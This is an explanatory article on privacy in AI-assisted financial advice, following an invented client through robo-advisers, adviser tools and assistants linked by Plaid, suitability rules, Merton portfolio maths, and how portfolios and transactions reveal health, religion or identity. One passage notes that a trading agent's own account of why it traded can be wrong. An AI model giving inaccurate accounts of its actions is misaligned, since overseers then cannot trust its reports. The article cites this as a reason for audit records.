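# Privacy in AI-assisted financial advice: what risk-assessment and trading agents learn about clients, how it leaks, and what limits exposure

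## How automated financial advice uses a client's data

Automated financial advice uses software to work out how a person should invest, based on a client profile of facts such as age, income, debts, holdings, goals and attitude to risk. Firms have sold such advice to the public since the 2010s, mostly through online questionnaires. Newer services use the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which can read a client's bank transactions, discuss them with the client and, in some products, place trades. Advice that fits a client closely tends to need more private information. The privacy problem is who else receives that information and what they can learn from it.

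Ana, an invented client, is 52 and earns $95,000 a year. She has $180,000 invested, owes $210,000 on her mortgage and plans to retire at 65. She also pays a cancer clinic every month. She asks whether she is taking too much risk, and she wants her portfolio adjusted. Most of these facts are clearly relevant to the answer. The clinic payments are relevant too, because they affect how much she can afford to lose, but they are probably the fact she would least want a stranger to know.

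### From questionnaires to agents

The older kind of service is the robo-adviser, a regulated service that turns a questionnaire into a managed portfolio with little or no human involvement. In *Should you trust AI to manage your money?* (Roberts, 2026), Sam Nordstrom, a product manager at the US broker Robinhood, said the early ones put each customer into one of about 20 baskets of exchange-traded funds, which are funds whose shares trade like a company's stock. In the simplest version, each answer earns points and the total determines the basket, so two clients with the same total get the same portfolio. Nordstrom was promoting a newer product and had reason to make the old ones sound crude. But their simplicity had a privacy benefit, because the firm learned only what the form asked. If no question covered medical bills, the firm would not learn about Ana's clinic.

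The newer services use a language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever text it receives. The model can't access Ana's accounts on its own, so her mortgage can affect the answer only if other software includes it in the text sent to the model. That text usually goes to the computers of the company that runs the model.

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a database, a search engine or a broker's order system. For each call, the model writes a request, and ordinary software sends the request and any data in it to the outside tool. The reply is added to the text the model is working from, and the model continues. By the end of a long task, that text may contain much more about the client than they typed.

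Connecting an agent to each tool used to take custom programming. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that replaces much of that work, so a broker can build one connection that any agent following the standard can use. In *The Next Wave Arrives*, a review of financial AI agents for the US nonprofit FinRegLab, Quick, Colter and colleagues (2025) contrast agents with the fixed scoring models lenders have long used, which always give the same output for the same inputs. Older advice services also put a fixed set of answers through a fixed formula, but an agent chooses as it goes which data to fetch and which outside software to contact. Quick and colleagues warn that people in the industry use the word "agent" loosely, sometimes for chatbots that can only give advice.

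Bank data often reaches these systems through a data aggregator, a company that passes account data from banks and brokers to apps with the customer's permission. The most relevant aggregator here is Plaid, which supplies the data after the customer chooses a bank, proves who they are and approves the connection. The customer does not have to give the app a banking password. Two competing AI assistants depend on Plaid. The Next Web noted that the AI search company Perplexity added Plaid connections for brokerage, checking, savings and credit card accounts on 14 May 2026, a day before OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own.

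### Three arrangements

Ana could put her question to a firm's own robo-adviser, such as Robinhood Strategies, which has moved some way from the questionnaire model. Roberts describes it as an AI tool that human advisers guide, with 250,000 customers paying an average of $250 a year. Robinhood says it can handle situations that the old baskets could not, such as a client whose wealth is mostly in stock options or one who plans to buy a home. To do that, it has to know about the stock options and the home. Ana would deal with a single regulated firm that holds her profile and runs her portfolio.

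Ana could instead see a human adviser who uses AI tools. In autumn 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched Claude for Financial Advisors. Cohen (2026), in *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT*, lists the broker Charles Schwab among its partners, along with several makers of software that advisers already use. Roberts reports an earlier deal between Anthropic and LPL Financial, whose tools serve tens of thousands of advisers and institutions with around 8 million customers in total. At Morgan Stanley, staff use AI to take in client data before advising on matters such as retirement accounts and gift tax. A language model could therefore process Ana's file even if she never uses an AI product herself.

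Ana could instead connect a general assistant to her own accounts. *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced this feature on 15 May for US subscribers to OpenAI's most expensive individual plan, and OpenAI extended it to the cheaper Plus plan on 25 June. It works with more than 12,000 financial institutions. ChatGPT can then read her balances, transactions, investments and liabilities, but it cannot see full account numbers or change anything in her accounts. It can also save what she says about her goals and obligations as "financial memories" for later conversations.

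OpenAI illustrated the benefit of account data by publishing two answers to the same request for help with saving. Without the data, ChatGPT offered general tips such as eating takeout less often. With it, ChatGPT noted that the user had spent about $1,620 on dining and drinks since February and proposed a cap of $450 a month. The example shows how account data makes advice more specific, but a company's own demonstration doesn't test the quality of that advice. In American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*, Zor Gorelov, who founded the banking-assistant company Kasisto, argued that even a polished answer to "Can I afford a Tesla?" is shallow without a person's full financial picture.

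Anthropic followed on 5 November with a test version of Claude Personal Finance for paying US subscribers. According to Keverenge's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (2026), it also connects through Plaid, with read-only access, and analyses up to two years of transactions. It would suit Ana badly because Claude cannot see investment holdings through the feature, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026). It could read up to 24 monthly payments to the clinic but none of the portfolio she is asking about, unless she typed the holdings in herself.

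Shannon Reid, president of Osaic, a US firm with more than 10,000 advisers, told Cohen there was "no way" she would give her bank details to an AI tool that no regulator oversees. Osaic competes with such tools for clients. It is also experimenting with Claude for its own workforce, so her objection is to the third arrangement, not to AI in advice generally.

### How many people ask AI about money

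The best-grounded US figure comes from the polling company Gallup, which found that 18% of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had asked an AI tool (Kemp, *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*). Since about three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, that is 13 or 14% of all adults. Gallup surveyed 5,075 people aged 21 and over between 20 March and 6 April 2026, using a panel that it recruits by random sampling (Morga, 2026, *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance*). The margin of error for the whole sample was 1.8 percentage points. About a quarter of Gen Z and millennial guidance-seekers had used AI, compared with 7% of baby boomers.

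TD Bank announced a much higher figure in March 2026, when 55% of the 2,500 consumers in its annual survey said they had asked a language model for financial advice, up from 10% a year earlier. That is hard to accept as a national figure, because only 49% of the 5,119 US adults Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed on 17–23 February used chatbots for any purpose, as The Next Web (2026) reported. TD's respondents were probably keener on technology than the country as a whole, or they read the question broadly.

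The steep growth in TD's survey is doubtful too. PYMNTS's *Consumers Ask AI Twice*, which draws on a repeated consumer survey, put the share who had used generative AI to manage money in the past year at 23.1% in September 2025, 26.7% in May 2026 and 22.5% in September 2026. Use has clearly risen over a longer period. The FINRA Foundation's *The machines are coming (with personal finance information). Do we trust them?* found that in 2024 just 5% of a random, nationally representative sample of 1,033 consumers reported using AI for financial guidance. The surveys' questions differ too much to calculate a growth rate.

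Estimates of how many investors use AI depend heavily on who is surveyed. YouGov surveyed 2,420 US adults online on 26 June 2026. Of the 854 who invested without a current adviser, 14% used AI to learn about investment products or strategies, and 9% had some money with a robo-adviser. In *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, reports that four in five less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. But it surveyed only 666 people aged 18 to 40, through an online platform on 24 July 2026, and all of them already invested or were considering it. *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings*, published by the accounting firm EY in April 2026, reports that 49% had done so in the previous six months, based on a survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 countries. OpenAI says that more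 than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money.

These figures are a poor guide to how much financial data AI companies hold. Most of the surveys would count someone who asked a chatbot what an index fund is, without disclosing a balance, the same way as a user who had connected every account. The figures also leave out people whose advisers use the AI on their behalf, like Ana in the second arrangement.

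### Four steps, and who receives data at each

In every arrangement, automated advice collects the client's profile, scores the risk, recommends a portfolio, and then places trades and monitors them.

The arrangements differ most in how they collect the profile. With a robo-adviser, Ana fills in a form, and her answers go to the firm and any suppliers that host its systems. With a human adviser, several companies may already hold information about her. The partners in Claude for Financial Advisors include Wealthbox, which makes client-record software, and the portfolio-software companies Orion and Addepar. An AI tool with access to such systems can combine facts that were previously held separately. If Ana connects her accounts to ChatGPT, the data goes from her bank and broker to Plaid and then to OpenAI. It includes the clinic payments as ordinary transactions, even if she never mentions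 them.

Scoring the risk means weighing Ana's risk tolerance, which is how much loss she is willing to accept, and her capacity for loss, which is how much she could afford. If her investments fell by 30%, she would lose $54,000, nearly seven months' pay. She might be calm about that and still be unable to afford it, because her mortgage is larger than her portfolio and she has 13 years left to work. A fixed formula can calculate the score on the firm's own computers, so no one new receives her data. If a language model does the scoring, her profile becomes part of the model's input, and the company that runs the model receives it too, unless the advice firm runs the model itself.

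The recommendation must then suit the client's circumstances, goals and ability to bear loss. Early robo-advisers looked up the basket of investments that matched the client's score. An agent may instead search fund databases and research services, such as the Morningstar app inside ChatGPT that Cohen describes, and the operator of each service receives whatever the request contains. A search for cautious funds suited to retirement in 2039 reveals very little about the client. Adding that the client is 52 and pays a cancer clinic would reveal much more and probably return much the same funds.

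A broker has to receive each trade order and know whose account it belongs to. ChatGPT and Claude cannot place orders with read access alone, so Ana would have to place them herself. Robinhood, by contrast, has let retail customers use AI agents to trade since May 2026. After the trades, the service continues to collect data because it needs current balances to check whether the portfolio still suits Ana.

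*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents that run on language models, identifies three ways these agents differ from the software that has placed trades for decades. Nobody has written down the logic behind their decisions. They may decide differently when given identical inputs. They also keep memories from one session to the next, outside the account books that a firm reconciles every day. For Ana, that last difference means that a detail the agent stored in March could affect an order in June.

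Ren and colleagues want firms to keep enough evidence for an outside reviewer to reconstruct any decision, including the agent's inputs, its memory, the messages between agents and any human approvals. They have a strong case, because an agent's own account of why it traded can be wrong. But if the agent manages Ana's money, those records will contain much of her profile, and the firm will have to keep them long after the trade.

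## Which personal facts the advice needs

Data minimisation means collecting and passing on only the personal data that the stated purpose needs. EU data-protection law requires it, and in any country it reduces the data that could be stolen from a firm. Financial regulation, however, pushes firms to collect more. A firm must judge suitability, meaning whether a recommendation fits the client's circumstances, goals and ability to bear loss, so it has to ask about all of those things. An adviser who put Ana into stocks without asking about her mortgage would protect her privacy but fail to check whether she could bear a loss.

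Both duties depend on what the advice is for. Planning Ana's whole retirement takes more facts than telling her whether her portfolio is too risky. A simple test of whether a fact is needed is whether changing it could change the recommendation.

### What regulators tell firms to ask

US brokers who advise ordinary investors must follow Regulation Best Interest, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2019. The current text, *Regulation best interest* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lists nine items in a customer's investment profile: age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, investment objectives, investment experience, time horizon, liquidity needs (the need to turn investments into cash quickly) and risk tolerance. The profile also includes anything else the customer discloses in connection with the recommendation.

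FINRA's *2111. Suitability* contains the same list. FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, applies the rule only where Regulation Best Interest does not apply, mostly to recommendations to companies and institutions.

FINRA's guidance on Rule 2111 lets a firm leave a field in a client's profile blank if it documents why the field is irrelevant. Liquidity needs, for example, may not matter for clients to whom the firm recommends only securities that are easy to sell. If a client refuses to reveal investments held elsewhere, the broker may not guess at them, but can still make a recommendation if the remaining facts give it a reasonable basis. FINRA also considers it better practice to gather as much relevant information as possible, which is compatible with data minimisation only if firms interpret "relevant" strictly.

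A detailed regulation under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, has a longer list. Britain kept that regulation, with some changes, after leaving the EU, as *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*. On finances, firms must ask, where relevant, about the source and size of regular income, assets including cash and property, and regular commitments. On objectives, they ask how long the client wants to hold the investment, what it is for and how much risk the client wants. On knowledge and experience, they ask which products the client knows, how often and how much the client has traded, and the client's education and profession. Unlike the American list, this one includes education and profession but not tax status.

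*Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, adds marital status, family situation and job security as facts that may matter. ESMA expects firms to collect more information for complex or illiquid products, and more from a client who wants comprehensive advice than from one investing a small sum. The advice must meet the same standard even when a firm collects less. A firm that doesn't obtain the information it needs must not make a recommendation, so a European client has less room to hold facts back than an American one.

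A deal that EU negotiators reached in December 2025 would have shortened the list. Advisers recommending diversified, simple and cheap products would no longer have had to assess the client's knowledge and experience, according to A&O Shearman's *Council of EU and EP reach provisional agreement on proposed retail investment*. The European Parliament rejected the deal in November 2026 by 300 votes to 286. Members complained that it would add bureaucracy without protecting investors any better, according to a report by the German news agency dpa, *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger*, in Ostfriesen-Zeitung. For now, firms must still assess clients' knowledge and experience. The file is with the member states, according to *Plenary round-up* (2026) from the Parliament's research service, EPRS.

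Under anti-money-laundering rules, a US broker must obtain a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. These details establish who Ana is, but only her date of birth helps anyone judge how much risk suits her. The firm can therefore withhold the rest from the software that scores her risk.

### How a risk score becomes a portfolio

The textbook way to choose how much to hold in stocks, which the economist Robert Merton worked out in 1969, weighs the extra return that stocks offer against their risk. If w is the share of the portfolio in stocks, the investor wants to make this quantity as large as possible:

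w × (expected excess return) − ½ × γ × w² × variance

The expected excess return is how much more stocks should earn than safe assets. Variance is the square of volatility, a measure of how widely returns swing from year to year. γ (gamma) measures the client's dislike of risk. As w rises, the gain grows in a straight line, but the penalty grows with the square of w. The best share is the point at which a little more stock adds as much penalty as return:

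w = (expected excess return) / (γ × variance)

With an assumed excess return of 5%, volatility of 16% and γ = 3, Ana's stock share is w = 0.05 / (3 × 0.16²), or about 65%. She would hold about $117,000 of her $180,000 in stocks and $63,000 in safer assets. If she now has $150,000 in stocks, she is taking too much risk. Commercial services divide the money among more kinds of asset and use their own scoring, but many follow the same logic.

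Only γ describes Ana, and it has a large effect. She would hold 98% in stocks with γ = 2 but only 39% with γ = 5. The market forecasts matter too, since cutting the forecast excess return to 4% would lower her share to 52% even if nothing about her changed.

### How well questionnaires measure dislike of risk

Firms can't look up a client's γ, so they estimate it from answers to questions. Those answers predict behaviour to some degree. In *Individual Risk Attitudes* (2011), Thomas Dohmen and colleagues used a survey in which about 22,000 people in Germany rated their own willingness to take risks. They also ran an experiment with 450 people, in which the rating was a good predictor of the risks people actually took.

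Two other findings cast doubt on relying on a questionnaire. In lottery experiments that Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002, people became more cautious as real stakes rose, but barely changed their choices as imaginary stakes rose, and a questionnaire can offer only imaginary losses. In *Time Varying Risk Aversion* (2018), Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales studied clients of an Italian bank before and after the 2008 financial crisis. The clients' measured dislike of risk rose substantially, and those whose dislike had risen sold more of their stocks. Their answers tracked their behaviour, but answers from before the crash would have been out of date by the time clients were deciding whether to sell.

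ESMA wants firms to ask what loss a client would accept over a given period, instead of whether the client feels comfortable with risk. It also tells them to check clients' self-assessments against facts such as income and debts. For Ana, a better question might be whether she could accept losing $35,000 in a year, which is what a 30% fall in stocks would cost her with 65% of her portfolio in stocks. This wording improves the estimate without requiring her to reveal more about her life.

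### Ana's data, field by field

The formula doesn't include a mortgage or a retirement date, and in Merton's simplest version even the number of years ahead makes no difference. These facts still matter because real clients have salaries, bills and dates by which they need the money. A firm can allow for them by raising γ when the client could not afford a large loss. If Ana's answers suggest γ = 3 but her debts and age suggest γ = 4, a cautious firm would use 4 and put 49% of her money, about $88,000, in stocks.

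| Fact about Ana | Could it change w? | What the calculation needs |
|---|---|---|
| She is 52 and plans to retire at 65 | Yes | Years until she needs the money |
| She earns $95,000 | Yes, because a salary helps to replace losses | A rough figure and how secure the job is |
| She owes $210,000 on her mortgage | Yes | Monthly payment, interest rate and years left |
| She pays a cancer clinic | Yes, if the costs will last or she may stop work early | Expected cost and duration |
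| She has $180,000 invested | Not in the formula, where the total only converts w into dollars | The total |
| Her individual holdings | Yes, if one company dominates | The share in stocks and any large single holding |
| Names of the shops she uses | No | At most, her total monthly spending |
| Her account number | No | Nothing, until someone places an order |
| Her name and home address | No | At most, her state, for tax |

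The right-hand column reveals much less than the left, but it is enough for the advice because small errors in w cost very little. The yearly cost of holding the wrong share is ½ × γ × variance × (error)². For Ana, being 5 percentage points off costs the equivalent of about $17 a year, and being 25 points off costs about $430. Twenty baskets of funds, spaced evenly from no stocks to all stocks, would also be about 5 points apart, so an older kind of robo-adviser couldn't act on a finer estimate. Once the firm knows that Ana's salary is roughly $95,000, the exact figure would add almost nothing to the calculation. The cost formula leaves out one serious danger, that Ana might have to sell stocks after a crash to pay her bills, so the facts about her debts and cash needs deserve more care than the rest.

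### Whether more data gives better advice

Many advisers believe that knowing more about a client improves their advice. In CFA Institute's *Personalization vs privacy in data-driven wealth management* (2024), Leah Jones, a partner at the US advice firm Hightower Bethesda, compares her work to a doctor's, in which a fuller picture allows a better diagnosis. Her clients can link outside retirement accounts to her firm's portal so that both sides see everything. The comparison is a good one, but doctors also choose which tests to order, and advisers can likewise choose which facts to collect.

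Hidden debt is a good argument for letting the adviser see a client's full finances. Suppose Ana owes $20,000 on credit cards at 22% interest and is too embarrassed to mention it. She pays $4,400 a year in interest, while $20,000 in stocks would earn an expected $1,000 a year more than safe assets. She should pay off the cards before considering which investments to buy. Linked accounts would reveal the debt even if she left it off a questionnaire.

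Concentrated holdings can matter even more. Suppose half of Ana's stocks are shares in her employer, with volatility of 40%, and that these shares otherwise rise and fall with the market and have the same expected return. Her overall stock volatility then rises from 16% to about 24%. If she kept that mix, the formula would cut her stock allocation from 65% to 28%, or about $51,000. Her salary depends on the same company, which adds to her risk.

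Tax can reverse the advice. If Ana has $150,000 in stocks, moving to the recommended $117,000 means selling $33,000. By the cost formula, that move is worth about $230 a year. But if she paid $13,000 for the shares and holds them in an ordinary taxable account, a 15% tax on the $20,000 gain would cost $3,000, or 13 years of that benefit. She would probably owe some of that tax eventually, so the switch would pay for itself sooner. If she holds the shares in a retirement account, the switch would trigger no tax, and she should make it. Under the rules in *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, firms must collect information on existing investments before recommending a switch and be able to show that the benefits exceed the costs.

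None of these cases requires a list of card purchases. The firm needs only the balance and interest rate of the hidden debt, and only the company's name and the amount for the concentrated holding. Tax advice needs the most detail, because the firm has to know the purchase price of each holding and the type of account, but the investment records contain both. For budgeting, an assistant that suggests a monthly limit on restaurant spending does need spending by category, but not the name of each restaurant.

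The raw record has two advantages over a summary. It is less prone to error, since people forget bills and misstate their spending, and it may reveal something nobody thought to ask about. Ordinary software can provide much of the first advantage by calculating totals from the full record and passing only the results to the agent. The second advantage is harder to replace, and the case for full access rests mainly on it.

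That case also assumes that advisers use what they collect, but the evidence that human advisers do so is poor. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) found that Canadian advisers put clients into similar portfolios regardless of the clients' risk preferences and stage of life. An adviser's own portfolio was a good predictor of the client's. The data came from four large firms and covered 1999 to 2012, according to Chicago Booth's *Are You Responsible for Your ‘Passive’ Investments?*. Client characteristics and adviser preferences together explained only 31% of the differences in how much clients held in stocks. The average client paid more than 2.7% a year in fees for advice that hardly reflected the profile they had handed over.

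Language models have a similar weakness. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that their investment recommendations depended mainly on the client's stated risk tolerance and changed little with age, income, timeline or the need for cash. Two other papers from the same year found some adjustment. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), the recommended share in stocks averaged around 65% and declined after about age 45, though less steeply than in a typical fund designed for a retirement date. The match with Ana's figure is a coincidence. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that GPT, Gemini and Llama all changed their risk profiles when the researchers varied age, wealth and experience, but by different amounts. Without any client details, Llama was the most cautious and GPT the most variable.

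These results are compatible, because a model can reduce stocks with age and still give far more weight to a client's stated tolerance. *One Size Fits None* examined single answers, and it proposes further work on conversations in which the model gathers facts itself and on profiles drawn from real financial data. Newer models may also do better. But if a model ignores a client's income, sending it the income exposes the client for no benefit. Suitability still requires someone to consider income, but the firm can do that part of the assessment with a fixed formula on its own computers.

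David Hurd, who leads EY's wealth-management work in Canada, told CFA Institute that a firm unable to show clients the value of their data was "probably better off just not asking for it". He was concerned about the business risk of disappointing clients, but his conclusion matches the principle of data minimisation.

### Illness that shortens the horizon

It is harder to judge whether the advice needs Ana's clinic payments. Regulation Best Interest and the MiFID II list include time horizon and liquidity needs but don't name health, though a serious illness can change both of those needs. If Ana expects to pay the clinic $600 a month for four more years, setting aside $28,800 in cash leaves $151,200 to invest. Keeping 65% of that in stocks comes to about $98,000, or $19,000 less than before. If she may have to stop work at 57 instead of 65, she could lose eight years' salary, or $760,000,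 which is more than four times her portfolio. Either change could alter the advice substantially, and Ana can report both without naming a disease.

An agent that reads her transactions sees the clinic's name and 24 payments, but not the expected cost or the date she might stop work. The payments might be for her own treatment, debt from a past illness, or her mother's care. FINRA does not let brokers make assumptions about facts that a customer declines to provide, and a prognosis guessed from bank data would be a particularly bad assumption. The agent should ask whether she expects large costs or an early retirement, which gets it a better answer from less sensitive data.

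With only the summary, the adviser loses the chance to raise matters that Ana hasn't considered. She is 52, and withdrawals from a US retirement account before 59½ usually incur a 10% penalty, but the law makes exceptions for large medical bills, disability and terminal illness. A human adviser who knew the diagnosis could tell her which might apply. A firm could instead tell every client about the exceptions, though clients tend to skip general notices. Keeping the diagnosis private therefore makes Ana more likely to miss an exception, and she is the right person to decide whether to accept that risk.

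If she does tell her broker about the illness in connection with a recommendation, the broker must take it into account. The rule's wording is less clear on whether a payment visible in a linked account counts as "disclosed" by the customer. If it does, a broker that connects to more accounts must also consider more information.

### Ethical preferences that reveal beliefs

A client's ethical preferences are harder to replace with a summary. Suppose Ana asks to avoid alcohol, gambling, pork and anything that pays interest. Her stock share might stay at 65%, but the $63,000 outside stocks could no longer go into ordinary bonds, so the request changes the recommendation. It also strongly suggests that she is a practising Muslim. Other exclusions, such as weapons makers or oil companies, may hint at a client's politics. With the illness, the firm could use a cost and a date in place of the diagnosis,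 but here it needs the same instruction that reveals the personal information.

European firms must ask whether clients have sustainability preferences and, if so, what kind and for how much of the portfolio. ESMA also allows them to ask which economic activities a client wants to exclude, including those that conflict with the client's ethical views. The US list doesn't include these preferences, so they come up only if the client mentions them or the broker treats them as part of the client's objectives.

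ESMA (2026), reporting on checks of 245 firms by 29 national regulators, found that firms generally grouped the harms a client wanted considered into broad categories such as environmental or social. Only a few collected detailed preferences. ESMA considers the limited detail a weakness because it makes matching products to clients harder. It also gives clients some privacy, because "environmental" describes millions of people, while a list of four exclusions may narrow the client down to a congregation. A broad category is enough for a client who wants a generally greener fund, but a client with religious rules to follow has to reveal her specific exclusions to get a portfolio she can accept.

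ESMA did ask firms not to collect sustainability preferences again when they already have recent answers, unless they have a material reason to think something has changed. This does not disadvantage the client, and it limits how often Ana must state her beliefs. But once she owns the funds that fit those beliefs, anyone who can see her holdings may be able to work them out.

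## What can be inferred from portfolios, trades and spending

Inference means working out a fact about a client that the client did not state, such as guessing Ana's religion from the funds she owns. In a disclosure, a stated fact itself reaches someone, as when an adviser emails Ana's file to the wrong address. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a security study of an AI system, uses the term "attribute inference" for attacks on sensitive properties that nobody has explicitly disclosed. A firm could encrypt Ana's file, never leak it and still expose her, because its service has to produce orders, recommendations and messages that depend on the file and that other people see.

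### Running the portfolio formula backwards

An observer who can see Ana's stock share, w, can solve Merton's formula for her dislike of risk, γ:

γ = (expected excess return) / (w × variance)

With a forecast excess return of 5% and volatility of 16%, Ana's 65% in stocks implies γ = 0.05 / (0.65 × 0.0256), or about 3. If her share falls to 40% under the same forecast, the implied γ is about 4.9. Few people become that much more cautious for no reason, so an observer might suspect that she has lost her job, fallen ill or started a divorce. The observer can't tell which from γ alone, but might with one more fact, such as a monthly payment to a clinic. A careful firm makes the signal stronger, because if it responds to her illness by raising γ, as it should, the illness changes her portfolio.

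To get γ right, the observer needs to know her share of stocks across all her investments and the forecasts behind the portfolio. Noticing a change in γ takes less information. With a forecast of 4% instead of 5%, the two values of γ would be 2.4 and 3.9, and the second would still be about 1.6 times the first. The observer doesn't need to know her wealth either, because the formula uses only the percentage she holds in stocks.

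Several ordinary events would produce the same fall from 65% to 40% while Ana's γ stayed at 3.

| What happens | Why the share falls to 40% | How an observer could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Ana deposits $112,500 in cash | Her $117,000 of stocks is now part of $292,500 | The account grows and she sells nothing |
| She sells $45,000 of funds at a loss to reduce her tax, and holds cash meanwhile | US rules deny her the loss if she buys the same funds within 30 days | She buys them back a month later |
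| She moves $75,000 of stocks to another broker | The first broker now sees $42,000 of stocks out of $105,000 | Only from the second broker's records |
| The service cuts its forecast excess return from 5% to about 3.1% | The formula gives every client less stock | Other clients' shares fall too |

Ana's broker could rule out most of these from its own records, but someone who sees only her percentages could not. A falling market would also lower her stock share, but a 30% drop in stocks would take it only from 65% to about 57%.

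The inferred level of γ depends on what the observer counts as wealth. *Dynamic Estimates Of The Arrow-Pratt Absolute And Relative Risk Aversion Coefficients* (2022) reviews older studies whose results differed because they treated different assets as riskless, including homes, savings accounts and even corporate bonds. If Ana's home were worth $400,000, she would own $190,000 of it after the mortgage. Counting that as a safe asset would cut her stock share to 32% and double her implied γ to about 6.

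Joint accounts complicate these inferences. In *Portfolio Choice of Spouses with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences over Shared Household Consumption* (2026), a couple's γ is roughly the average of the two partners' values, weighted by how much say each has. If Ana, with a γ of 3, began investing jointly with an equally influential partner whose γ was 6.8, the household's γ would be about 4.9. An observer could correctly infer from the rise that her life had changed, but would be wrong to conclude that she had become more risk-averse.

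### Estimates from real investors

*Risk Preferences and Efficiency of Household Portfolios* (Capponi and Zhang, 2020) applies a version of the reversed formula to 54,141 accounts at a large discount broker, using monthly records from 1991 to 1996. Real portfolios rarely match the textbook ideal, so the paper finds the ideal portfolio nearest to each account and calculates the γ that would lead someone to choose it. The implied γ rose when the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, rose. An observer should therefore compare Ana's implied γ with that of other clients in the same month before interpreting a change in hers.

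Their median γ was about 67, which is hard to take literally when Ana's is 3. They estimated the market from 49 industry portfolios and looked only at stocks, so the level probably means little outside their model. Personal and account details explained just 3.1% of the variation in γ, so γ is a poor guide to a client's age or income. An outsider also could not have guessed γ from those details, so seeing the portfolio reveals something new.

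A robo-adviser could use the same kind of inference for the client's benefit. In *Robo-advising*, Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019) designed one that occasionally asks the investor to pick a portfolio and estimates γ from the pick. They wanted an alternative to questionnaires, and cite an experiment in which six standard ones gave poorly matching results for the same person. Their model assumes that people follow their true γ only on average, because stress, mood and mistakes affect each choice. One choice is therefore weak evidence, and the adviser takes longer to learn about an erratic investor. An outside observer would face the same difficulty, so a broker with years of trades could estimate γ better than someone with a single snapshot.

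Portfolios can reveal more than risk aversion. In *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data*, Cha, Pham and colleagues (2025) estimated investors' risk aversion, sensitivity to trading costs, and interest in environmental and social investing. The investors were synthetic, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on real people, who may avoid oil companies for reasons unrelated to the climate.

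### What spending reveals

Anyone who can read a payee's name can draw some inferences from spending. A regular donation to a mosque suggests the client's religion, a bill from a fertility clinic suggests a health concern, and a payment to a divorce lawyer suggests a failing marriage. Language models make it easy to draw such inferences about everyone, even when a human reader would not recognize the payee's name.

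A major Japanese bank already uses payment records to infer what tens of millions of its customers are like, for marketing. Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito (2026) describe the system they built for the bank in *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"*. Staff used to read individual transactions and write short descriptions of customers by hand. Now a language model reads about 50,000 common payment patterns, each made up of a payee and the direction of the payment, and describes the kinds of people likely to have each one. Ordinary software then attaches those descriptions to every customer whose payments match.

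The direction of a payment affects what can be inferred from it. Money sent to a music school suggests a parent or a learner, while money received from it suggests a teacher. The same reasoning would distinguish a mosque's donors from its employees. Mitsuhashi and colleagues estimate that having a model read every customer's history separately would have cost between $10,000 and $100,000, and that the pattern method costs about 1/300 of that, so price is no longer much of an obstacle.

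The researchers tested the method on the Amazon purchases of 3,781 people who had also answered a survey about their lives. The score is how often the method would rank a person with a given trait above a person without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1. Pregnancy scored 0.78, a new child 0.74, wheelchair use 0.71 and diabetes 0.62. For job loss and divorce, they could not distinguish the results from guessing. Even a score of 0.78 would produce many false alarms, because only 145 of the 3,781 people had reported a pregnancy. The test did not cover religion, and the researchers published no accuracy figures for the bank itself. The system runs on the bank's own computers and leaves out sexual orientation on ethical grounds.

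Shopping may be poor evidence of a divorce, but bank records also contain rent, legal fees and transfers between partners. Mitsuhashi and colleagues cite an earlier system that used 60 million debit transactions to predict house moves, births, new relationships and breakups. In *Fusing Multifaceted Transaction Data for User Modeling and Demographic Prediction*, Resheff and Shahar (2017) predicted age, gender and marital status from bank transactions, and proposed treating a sudden change in the predicted profile as a sign of a life event or a stolen identity.

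Very short transaction histories may be enough to infer some traits. Polleti, Santana and Fontes (2025), in *Open Banking Foundational Model*, trained language models on the transactions of 10 million US and Canadian bank accounts. The models usually had fewer than 20 transactions per account. They did better than two older methods at inferring gender, age group, location and even first name, but worse at inferring income and balance. Polleti and colleagues, who work for the payments company Trustly, published only relative scores, so outsiders can't tell how often the models were right.

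A system that never receives a protected characteristic may still infer it from spending. *The Double-Edged Sword of Big Data and Information Technology for the Disadvantaged* (2023), which used open-banking records, found that women tended to spend more on fashion and groceries and to use more buy-now-pay-later credit. These are only tendencies, but a model that combines many of them could treat women differently even without data on clients' sex.

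Ana's messages can also reveal personal information. *Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) found that even small models could often classify Reddit commenters by gender, country and personality type better than a naive guess, though the results varied a lot by topic. If Ana asks a chatbot about early retirement and about how treatment affects sleep, it could infer that she may be ill without seeing her bank records.

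### Why removing names is not enough

A firm that wants to share transaction data can replace each customer's name with a code, which is called pseudonymisation when the firm keeps the key separately. In *Unique in the shopping mall*, De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015) tested how much protection this gives, using three months of card records for 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops, with no names or account numbers. They picked a few of each person's purchases at random and counted how many people in the file had bought from the same shops on the same days. Four purchases were enough to single out 90% of people.

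Suppose a colleague of Ana's remembers where she bought lunch on two days, a birthday card on another and shoes at the weekend. If only one coded record in the file matches all four purchases, the colleague can read the rest of that record, including the clinic.

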